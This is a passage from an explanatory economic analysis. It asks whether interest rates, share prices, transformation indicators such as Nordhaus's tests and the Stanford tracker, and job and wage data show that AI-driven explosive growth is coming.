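The investment firm PIMCO finds some support for the fiscal explanation. About half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up their money. But if AI news had made a government default less likely, insurance against it should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of five-year insurance. Congress might also give the extra revenue away through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the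 boom of the 1990s. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, names this risk in its simulation of AI and US debt.

This explanation works only for modest changes in growth. Lustig, Kung and Paron assume that real rates eventually rise about one for one with growth. If investors became certain of 30 percent growth, a bond paying 2 percent would be a terrible investment even if the government's finances were sound.

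A second explanation is that the gains go to people who save a lot. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss, an AI boom mainly enriches wealthy households, who save much of the money. The extra savings push interest rates down.

The third explanation challenges the argument from low rates more directly. In an April 2026 paper, the economist Caleb Maresca models AI that can do most human work. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

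In the model, workers live on their wages and can't buy risky assets such as shares, while investors receive most of the gains from AI. Workers expect AI to make their labour less valuable, so they save as much as they can in safe assets, even at a very low return. Suppose a worker expects her income to halve over the next ten years. Her consumption would shrink by 6.7 percent a year, and with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the formula implies that she would keep saving even at a loss of almost 6 percent a year. When people like her set the price of safe bonds, a low rate reflects the workers' fears and is weak evidence about total growth.

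For this to work, something must stop investors from borrowing the workers' savings at nearly zero interest and putting the money into AI for an extra return of 20 percent. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the general objection, and replied that asset prices mostly reflect the expectations of the wealthy, who would want to spend some of their future wealth now. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

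Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Maresca says the two papers mark the ends of the theoretical range. If so, an ordinary interest rate of about 2 percent does not by itself show that investors expect ordinary growth.

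### Why did yields rise in 2026?

In the Benzell and Fradkin interview, from no later than May 2026, Halperin gave the 10-year US real rate as 1.8 percent and the 30-year rate as 2.6 percent. The 10-year rate was in line with the previous 25 years, and the 30-year rate was a little high. Together they imply an average real rate of about 3.0 percent for the period from 10 to 30 years ahead. The formula gives the same rate for 2 percent growth when ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1.

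By early September, long-term yields on ordinary Treasury bonds had risen further, to their highest level in several years, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Higher expected inflation could explain part of that rise, so real yields may not have risen as much.

The 30-year real rate in Halperin's figures was a full point higher than at the end of 2022. A 25 percent chance of explosive growth would have about that effect. But there are at least three other explanations:

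- **Investment:** Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of the rise in Treasury yields between January and early June to this borrowing. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect this to add to the supply of long-term debt, which lenders will absorb only at higher yields.
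- **Deficits:** Investors used to accept a low return on US government debt because it seemed unusually safe. Lustig (2026), in *America’s Risky Debt*, argues that they now pay less for that safety.
- **Monetary policy:** Inflation was still well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target in July, which may have led investors to expect higher short-term rates, or to demand more compensation for risk.

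The effect of AI borrowing has limits. Horwich (2026) says in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, that weaker housing investment has offset this effect for now. MSCI adds that big technology companies' bonds have become less like government debt as investors demand higher returns on them, so the two compete less directly.

Monetary policy explains short-term rates better than 30-year ones. The Fed was cutting its rate in late 2025, but long-term real yields did not fall for long. In *High Treasury yields could slow AI boom*, Klement suggested that investors wanted compensation for political uncertainty and doubted the Fed's independence. Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to lower prices eventually, and he and others have argued for lower rates on that basis. Krugman disputes their argument in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*.

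Federal Reserve estimates of the neutral real interest rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down an economy, have also risen in other rich countries, so causes specific to the United States can't fully explain the increase. The average for eleven of these countries fell to about −0.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and has since risen to about 1.2 percent, according to Haver Analytics. That is the highest since before the crisis, but ordinary by earlier standards.

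PIMCO's figures show how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI. An expected real interest rate for five to ten years ahead rose by about one percentage point after January 2023. It fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days when AI companies released significant models, so it rose by about two points on all other days. The overall rise could be evidence that investors expect faster growth, but the fall on release days could be evidence against this.

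### Share prices

The boom in AI shares may look like better evidence of a coming transformation. A share's price depends on future profits, though, and on the interest rate investors use to discount them. If dividends are *D* and grow at a rate *g* forever, and investors demand 4 percentage points more than the safe rate *r*, the price is

P = D / (r + 0.04 − g)

An expected boom can make shares cheaper. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption and there is no risk of catastrophe, so that *r* = ρ + γ*g*. If ρ is 5 percent and γ is 1, growth cancels out and the price is 20 times dividends whether the economy grows by 2 percent or 10. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2 percent to 10 lowers the price from about 14 times dividends to about 7, because the higher interest rate outweighs the extra profits.

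Profits can also rise without growth. If an economy produces 100 and companies keep 10 as profit, replacing workers with cheaper machines might raise profits to 15 while output stays at 100. Shares would be worth 50 percent more if nothing else changed. If AI instead doubled output but competition forced companies to pass the gains on to customers, profits would stay at 10 and shareholders would gain nothing. Individual share prices are even harder to interpret, since Nvidia could take profits from other companies without the economy growing any faster.

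Investors might buy AI shares as insurance, because gains on the shares would make up for some of their lost pay if AI took their jobs. High share prices would then partly reflect fear of losing work. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually much around the release of new models. Share prices are good evidence that investors expect some companies to make a lot of money from AI, but weak evidence about economic growth.

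### How far should market prices move a forecast?

Ordinary interest rates count against a transformation only if investors would have seen it coming and rates would have risen as a result. Suppose explosive growth is going to start within ten years. A forecaster might think there is a 40 percent chance that investors already take it seriously enough to affect bond prices. Given the arguments of Maresca, Lustig and others, the forecaster might also give a 60 percent chance that such beliefs would push rates clearly above their usual range. The chance of unusually high rates is then 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, and the chance of ordinary ones is 76 percent. If no transformation is coming, ordinary rates might have a 95 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is

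0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8

which lowers a probability of 30 percent to about 26.

Someone with more faith in markets and in the standard formula might replace the 40 and 60 percent with 80 and 90. The ratio would then be about 0.3, and the probability would fall from 30 percent to 11 percent. The 40 and 60 percent seem more reasonable because no investor has lived through explosive growth, and economists who study bond yields disagree even about which way yields should move. Investors can also be slow to react to much simpler news. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan.

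The ratio should be further from 1 for forecasts of explosive growth within two or three years, because investors would have much more evidence by then. It should be very close to 1 for a transformation in the 2040s. The ratio also depends on what the forecaster already knows. Fradkin doubts that investors would expect 30 percent growth before other statistics had made it obvious. Halperin replies that interest rates move on expectations, while measures such as wages change only after the technology arrives. Both may be right. Interest rates could rise long before GDP does, and a forecaster who follows AI as closely as investors do could still learn little from them.

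A large rise in real interest rates would be more informative than the present calm. On the first set of assumptions, unusually high real rates have a 24 percent chance if a transformation is coming and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Such rates would therefore multiply the odds of a transformation by almost five, raising a 30 percent probability to 67 percent. Halperin said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real rates rose by even one more percentage point. Before treating a rise as a sign of AI, a forecaster should check that the price of insurance against a US default had not also risen, and that real rates had risen in countries with smaller deficits too.

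## What do indicators designed to detect a transformation show?

GDP, productivity and interest rates can each rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Several economists have therefore listed measures that would each move in a known direction if machines were replacing workers throughout the economy. So far, few of these measures have moved much, and most of those that have were already moving before generative AI existed.

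### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known list of indicators is by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he asked whether better computers could push economic growth above 20 percent a year, his threshold for a "singularity". In his model, an economy produces everything with workers and information capital, such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below 1, labour limits output and better computers eventually stop speeding up growth. If it is above 1, firms use more and more information capital, which helps produce still more of it, and growth rises without limit.

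In one simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely high, assuming that computers improve by 10 percent a year, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Nordhaus derived most of his six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015:

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
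|---|---|---|
| Capital could easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would rise | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income would rise | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital would grow faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
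| Information capital would be a growing share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Industries that use computers would show unexplained productivity gains | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

The last test checks for measurement error. If computers were improving faster than the statistics recorded, their users would seem to produce more from the same inputs.

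For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity. Capital's share of income would have to rise from roughly 40 percent to about 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 if it rose by 0.47 points a year. Information capital would take more than a century to reach its level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

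The dates are the weakest part of the argument. Nordhaus calls his projection primitive, and a straight line leaves out the acceleration his theory predicts. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that other models are possible. A reply to Nordhaus in *Are we approaching the singularity?* treats the six tests as only two separate pieces of evidence. On economic arguments alone, it puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, but still gives a meaningful chance to an early one. That estimate seems about right, given that the tests use data from before modern language models.

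### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month. Its Transformation Tracker follows 12 US measures, including three of Nordhaus's: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The researchers dropped the elasticity of substitution because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of it. They also dropped unrecorded productivity gains because regular data aren't available, but hope to add them using GDP-B, a measure that includes free services.

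The indicators do not include the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. Companies might build many machines before output rises much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine might produce far more, which would lower it. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines that produce 1.75 times their own cost annually. Capital in that economy would be worth about seven months of output, whereas US capital is now worth at least two years of output. Nordhaus's test would have treated that fall in the ratio as evidence against a singularity.

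To judge each measure, the Stanford researchers first fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They take the trend's value in 2010 and hold it flat from then on. A computer then simulates many paths that the measure could have taken after 2019 if it had fluctuated around that flat level as it used to fluctuate around its trend. Finally, the researchers compare the average over the latest year with the simulated values:

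- At or above the 95th percentile, meaning higher than at least 95 percent of simulated values, the measure is strong evidence of a transformation.
- From the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it is mild evidence.
- At or below the 20th percentile, it is contradictory evidence.
- Anything else is neutral.

The tracker's reading of 1 July 2026 was:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
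| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
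| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two measures as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral in May. By July, only the rating for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild.

### Is six out of twelve a lot?

Even if nothing unusual is happening, each measure has a 5 percent chance of a strong reading. If the 12 measures were independent, the chance of at least one strong reading would be

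1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

and the chance of two or more would be 12 percent. Six readings at or above the 80th percentile look more impressive. Chance alone would produce that many only about 2 percent of the time.

But the comparison is with a flat line, and the two strong measures were already rising before 2010. Suppose a share stood at 30 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.4 points every year since the 1990s. If the 95th percentile of the simulated values is 33 percent, the share would pass it in 2018 and count as strong evidence from then on, four years before the release of ChatGPT, without any change in its trend. The researchers chose this rule partly so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. The rule is reasonable for testing whether the economy is slowly becoming more automated, but it doesn't help much in testing whether AI has changed anything, because the continuation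 of an old trend is consistent with both the rapid-transformation and gradual-change views.

Without the two strong measures, four of the remaining ten are at or above the 80th percentile. Ten independent measures would produce at least four such readings about 12 percent of the time, so the result is slightly unusual at most. These measures aren't independent, so a single cause can move several at once, which makes a cluster of high readings more likely. Electricity is part of energy consumption, software appears in two of the ratios, and faster output growth would usually raise both measures of productivity.

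The data-centre boom could explain three of the four mild readings, because it requires computing equipment and electricity and may have raised interest rates. Rising prices can also increase computing equipment's share, because the tracker values equipment at current prices. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other inputs to data centres have become more expensive. If computing equipment is worth $20 billion out of a total of $100 billion and its price rises by 10 percent, its share rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, even if nobody has installed anything new.

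A neutral reading doesn't rule out a small productivity gain from AI. Because annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, it would have to be about one point above its old level to count as mild evidence and about two points above to count as strong evidence. AI may already have added up to half a point, which would leave the reading neutral. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, can therefore believe without contradiction that AI is already raising productivity, even though his own tracker shows no sign of it.

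The tracker is good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by mid-2026, which GDP already showed. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab see no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version of the tracker's page, the lab wrote that the measures would be consistent with AI-driven growth but would not prove that it was coming.

### What a rising capital share means

In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell, who also works on the tracker, says a rise in capital's share of income is probably the most robust sign. If robots and computers can do everything people can, and there are more and more of them, most income must go to their owners.

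Capital's share can also rise without any automation. Suppose a company sells goods for $100, pays its workers $60 and keeps $40. If competition weakens and it raises prices by 10 percent without losing customers, it keeps $50 out of $110, and capital's share goes from 40 to 45 percent. The official figures also include income that has little to do with machines. Nordhaus counted everything except employees' pay as capital income, including mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses. He notes that some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

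Automation need not raise capital's share of income, at least at first. In the bottleneck model, AI does some tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, so all the income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. Real AI systems cost money, and their owners would keep some of the gains, but cheap AI could still leave capital's share flat until machines did nearly all tasks.

The speed of any rise in the non-labor share of output would be more informative than the direction alone. Workers in US nonfarm businesses received 53 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, leaving a non-labor share of 47 percent. To reach Nordhaus's 80 percent within ten years, that share would have to rise by 3.3 points a year, seven times as fast as in the years after 2000. Two or three years at that pace would be hard to explain by anything in the recent past, but another half-point rise would be about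 equally likely with or without a transformation.

### Tracing a dollar through the supply chain

Two of the tracker's measures are designed to detect automation in particular industries. A company's own accounts can be misleading because the company may employ few people but buy parts from suppliers that employ many. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by measuring the fraction of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain.

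Imagine an economy with one chipmaker and one company that builds the machines for making chips. Each spends its revenue as follows:

| Out of every $100 in sales | Chipmaker | Machine builder |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | $30 | $20 |
| Workers | $20 | $40 |
| Purchases from the other company | $50 | $40 |

If *c* is the network-adjusted share for chips and *m* the share for machines, then

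c = 0.30 + 0.50m

m = 0.20 + 0.40c

The solution is *c* = 50 percent and *m* = 40 percent. Suppose robots replace everyone at the chipmaker, and its owners keep the $20 that used to go to workers. Capital now receives 100 percent of what the chipmaker pays its own workers and owners, but the network-adjusted share is only 75 percent because people still build the machines. It reaches 100 percent only when the machine builder has no workers either.

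Economists can solve the same kind of equations for the whole economy using official tables of what each industry buys from the others. Trammell says the US share for semiconductors is about 50 percent and has hardly changed. BEA publishes detailed figures for semiconductors only every five years, so the tracker follows the broader electronics industry, where the share is flat or falling slightly.

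A value near 100 percent in chip-making would matter because companies could then expand production without hiring more people at any stage. More chips would run more AI, which could automate other industries, so the measure might give an earlier warning than GDP. Trammell also warns that if armies could produce drones without workers, a dictator might no longer need the support of the population.

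High profits could cause a false alarm. If the chipmaker in the example doubled its prices while its costs and output stayed the same, and the machine builder still spent 40 percent of its revenue on chips, the network-adjusted share for chips would rise from 50 to 78 percent, more than if the chipmaker replaced all its workers. A forecaster who saw the share rise during a chip boom should check whether employment per chip had also fallen along the supply chain. The US figures could also miss automation abroad, and Trammell notes that many industries are more automated in Japan.

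### Healthy GDP and weak household income

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) offers a different set of warning signs. Chen emphasizes that the paper is a stress test of what could go wrong if AI spread quickly, not a forecast. Chen's concern is that GDP could look healthy while workers, who spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do, had less to spend. Chen calls the gap between output growth and growth in total pay "Ghost GDP".

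In Chen's model, workers spend 85 percent of their income, owners of capital spend 15 percent of theirs, and the labour share starts at 56 percent, so consumption is 54.2 percent of output. If AI raised output by 10 percent and cut the labour share to 46 percent, total consumption would fall by about 4 percent, because it would be only 47.2 percent of the larger output.

The result depends heavily on the 15 percent figure. Chen acknowledges that other research puts it at 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, consumption in the same example would rise by about 1 percent. GDP counts only what someone buys or adds to stock, so if consumption fell, other spending, such as investment in data centres, would have to rise to keep GDP from falling. In Chen's simulations, which vary all the assumptions together, the typical outcome is benign, but about 14 percent end in a crisis.

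The paper lists 11 predictions, each with the data that would test it and a result that would count against it. Four of them are:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell software by the user lose revenue | Existing customers' spending stays above 110 percent of the previous year's, and pricing by the user persists |
| Spending falls mainly among high earners | Spending falls equally at all incomes, or mainly among low earners |
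| Money changes hands less often while GDP grows | The ratio of GDP to the money supply is stable or rises |
| Borrowers with excellent credit fall behind on mortgages in technology hubs | Their rate of missed payments is at or below the national average |

The mortgage prediction is the most useful of these because few other causes would affect such borrowers specifically in technology hubs. The prediction about money is much weaker. The ratio of GDP to the money supply fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, but most of that fall came before generative AI.

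Ghost GDP is also a poor warning sign. US output per hour already grew about one percentage point faster than real hourly pay over the past year, while consumer spending kept growing, though the output and pay figures use different price indices. Even if Chen's warning signs appeared, they would show that households were in trouble, not that explosive growth was about to begin.

### Testing the assumptions behind the forecasts

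AI Frontiers proposes three tests of the assumptions that separate low growth forecasts from high ones. The first uses wages to see which jobs AI can do. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and electricians' pay holds up, AI is replacing only the easier work. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving into harder work too. The second test is whether adoption spreads from technology and finance into heavily regulated industries such as health care. The third is whether research output starts to depend on computing power rather than the number of researchers. Signs of this would include more patents per dollar or more successful clinical trials.

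In May 2026, all three indicators fit the lower forecasts better. Pay gaps were not shrinking, fewer than 10 percent of firms in most industries used AI, and scientific productivity had not picked up. The finding on scientific productivity may already be out of date in mathematics, where AI solved a famous open problem in September. Mathematics could easily progress first, since mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratories or patients.

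These tests could show a change earlier than the Stanford measures, because companies must adopt AI before it can change national income. But wider adoption in hospitals would mainly help show whether the OECD's forecast of about half a point of extra growth or Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points is closer. Only the research test bears directly on explosive growth, which in most models requires AI to speed up innovation.

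### Which changes would give a warning?

Trammell compares using measures like Nordhaus's to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. The measures may show a transformation only once it is under way. He thinks this delay in detection would be worst if AI first automated software research and affected the rest of the economy only later. If automation spread through factories and supply chains instead, the measures could give warning well in advance.

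| Path of change | Measures that might move before GDP growth | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Robots take over factories and chip-making industry by industry | Network-adjusted capital shares, computing equipment, electricity | Possibly years |
| AI first automates research inside a few companies | Computing equipment, research output per researcher | Short, and hard to tell from an investment boom |
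| People keep a few essential tasks until AI takes them all at once | AI use in regulated industries | Little or none from capital's share |
| AI replaces well-paid workers before new jobs appear | Labour share, high earners' spending, mortgage payments | Some, but of hardship rather than fast growth |

How much a calm reading should change a forecast therefore depends on which path the forecaster expects. Suppose explosive growth will start in 2032. If automation came through factories first, the tracker might have a 30 percent chance of still looking much as it does now in 2030. If automation came through AI research first, the chance might be 90 percent. A forecaster who thinks the two paths equally likely would average these to get 60 percent. If no transformation were coming, the chance might be 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, which would lower a 30 percent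 probability of explosive growth in 2032 to 21 percent. A forecaster who expected only the research path would go from 30 to 29 percent.

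## Can job and wage data tell the views apart?

Since late 2022, employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. But both views allow for a small early effect on beginners, so this decline is only weak evidence for one over the other. Data on experienced workers, and on output in the industries that employ them, should be more informative.

### Measuring exposure

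Economists rarely know who uses AI at work, so they usually compare occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most common scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Acemoglu also used. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software. If an occupation has ten tasks, and a model could speed up four of them alone and four more with extra software, its score is

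(4 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.6

A high score means that AI could help with a job, not that it will replace the person who does it. Records of how people use AI come closer to measuring replacement. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether the AI does a task for the user or helps the user do it. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines usage records with estimates of what language models could do in theory, and gives automated uses more weight.

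Comparisons based on exposure to AI share a weakness. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which differ from nursing or construction in many ways besides AI. More of them require a degree, and more can be done from home.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and used Eloundou's scores to divide occupations into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. In the exposed groups it was therefore

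1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19 percent

below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The 2025 version of the paper gave 13 percent, but that figure came from a calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the present measure the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points since then, not six.

Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Firms did not dismiss more young people, whose departures fell, but they cut hiring of young people by even more.

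Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have removed few jobs overall. The exposed occupations employed 57 percent of the young workers in 2022, and young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample. The missing jobs are therefore at most

0.1 × 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89) = 1.2 percent

of all jobs in the sample. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and infer a slight effect on total US unemployment.

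France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for workers over 50.

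The French figures count new contracts, while the American ones count everyone in a job. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures of young people from permanent jobs in the exposed French occupations also fell, by 23 percent. An employer that used to hire and lose 100 young people a year would now hire about 72 and lose 77. Its young workforce would shrink by only about five a year, although new graduates would find far fewer openings.

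In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell less in jobs that AI might take over than in jobs with little exposure to it. Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in the exposed jobs and from 4.0 to 3.3 percent in the others, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Something other than AI must therefore have reduced youth hiring in Canada, and the same thing may have contributed to declines elsewhere.

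### Is AI the cause?

Any slowdown in hiring affects beginners most. Take an office with 10 beginners and 90 experienced workers. Each year three beginners gain enough experience to join the older group, three experienced workers leave, and the office hires three new beginners. If it hires only one, it ends the year with eight beginners and 90 experienced workers, so total staff falls by 2 percent and the number of beginners by 20 percent. High interest rates, weak demand or AI could all have this effect.

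Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

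The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains part of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed US occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Reversing the boom accounts for 13 of those points, but the other 17 took the exposed occupations below their 2018–19 relative position, which a return to normal can't explain. Canadian firms may also have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021 to 1.9 percent by 2026.

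Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, this comparison removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Allowing for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance.

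ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The results differ mainly in education, health care and public administration.

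A direct test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their jobs and pay. They found a decline in jobs for beginners like the American one. But the share of beginners had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than about a third of a percentage point. Some 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so chatbots could explain at most

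0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

of a total fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks alone. The comparison would also miss an effect if firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they used it yet. In France, nearly 600 of about 6,000 firms reported intensive use of AI in early 2026. Since 2022, the trend in hiring young people had been weaker at these firms than at others, with no significant fall in total employment. The researchers measured AI use only in 2026, so they can't tell whether it came before the hiring trend weakened.

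The strongest American evidence that AI plays a part comes from the usage records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people ask Claude to do tasks for them, but shows no such pattern in those where people mostly ask for help. Interest rates alone can't easily explain this difference, though the comparison can't prove that AI caused it. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners somewhat, but an effect half the size of the headline 19 percent gap is at least as plausible as the full gap. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve call the effects on the labour market small and mixed so far, and think most of the transition is still to come.

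### Pay

If AI only replaced workers, employers would compete less for them, and pay would fall along with employment. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found that employment in the tenth of US industries most exposed to AI had fallen by 1 percent since late 2022, while total employment grew by 2.5 percent. Average weekly pay in those industries still rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide.

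Average pay can rise because firms hire fewer beginners. If 10 beginners earn $50,000 and 90 other workers earn $100,000, the average is $95,000. If five of the beginners' jobs disappear, the average rises to about $97,400, although nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Base pay for those who stayed had grown slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, and starting pay for young people showed no clear link to exposure. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

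Davis also compared occupations by the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners. Where experience adds nothing to pay, a typical difference in AI exposure goes with wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points slower in the more exposed occupations. Where experience adds a great deal, it goes with wage growth about 0.2 points faster. This fits the idea that AI can replace textbook knowledge but makes practical experience more valuable. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on the earnings of people who used chatbots, and found no effect even among those who used them daily.

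### Why total employment can stay steady

Jobs can disappear quickly in some occupations without much effect on the total, because most people who lose one job find another. The number of unemployed depends on how many people AI displaces and how long they search. If it displaces 5 percent of workers a year and each takes three months to find a job, unemployment rises by

0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25 percentage points

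If AI displaces 1 percent of workers a year, unemployment rises by only 0.25 percentage points, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. The steady US unemployment rate is therefore good evidence that AI isn't displacing 5 percent of workers a year, but it isn't evidence against 1 percent.

AI can also create demand for the workers it helps. Suppose AI halves the time an architect needs to design a house, and the fee falls by half. Architects will have more work than before if people order more than twice as many designs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes replacement and higher demand as opposing effects, and concludes that nobody can yet measure their net effect.

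Steady employment is compatible with explosive growth later. In the bottleneck model, displaced workers move to tasks that still need people, so everyone stays employed before and after the jump in growth. A forecaster who expects that path should learn almost nothing from total employment.

Movement between occupations should be easier to see. If 2 percent of workers moved from offices to care homes, the mix of occupations would change even though total employment stayed the same. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, looked for such changes. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the mix as broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this faster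 change began before generative AI was in wide use. The newer ADP data also show little movement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

Data on the mix of occupations don't show changes within a job. An accountant who now checks AI's work instead of preparing accounts is still counted as an accountant. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

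### Results that would separate the views

The entries in this table are inferences from each side's general arguments. The rapid-transformation view's predictions apply once AI can do whole jobs, since *AI 2027* forecasts fairly normal employment until then.

| Measure | Gradual-change view | Rapid-transformation view | Time needed to measure a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Employment falls in a few occupations over a decade or more | Employment falls across most office work within a few years | Months, with payroll data |
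| Pay across occupations | Experience keeps most of its value | Pay in exposed jobs falls relative to physical work, even for experienced people | One to two years |
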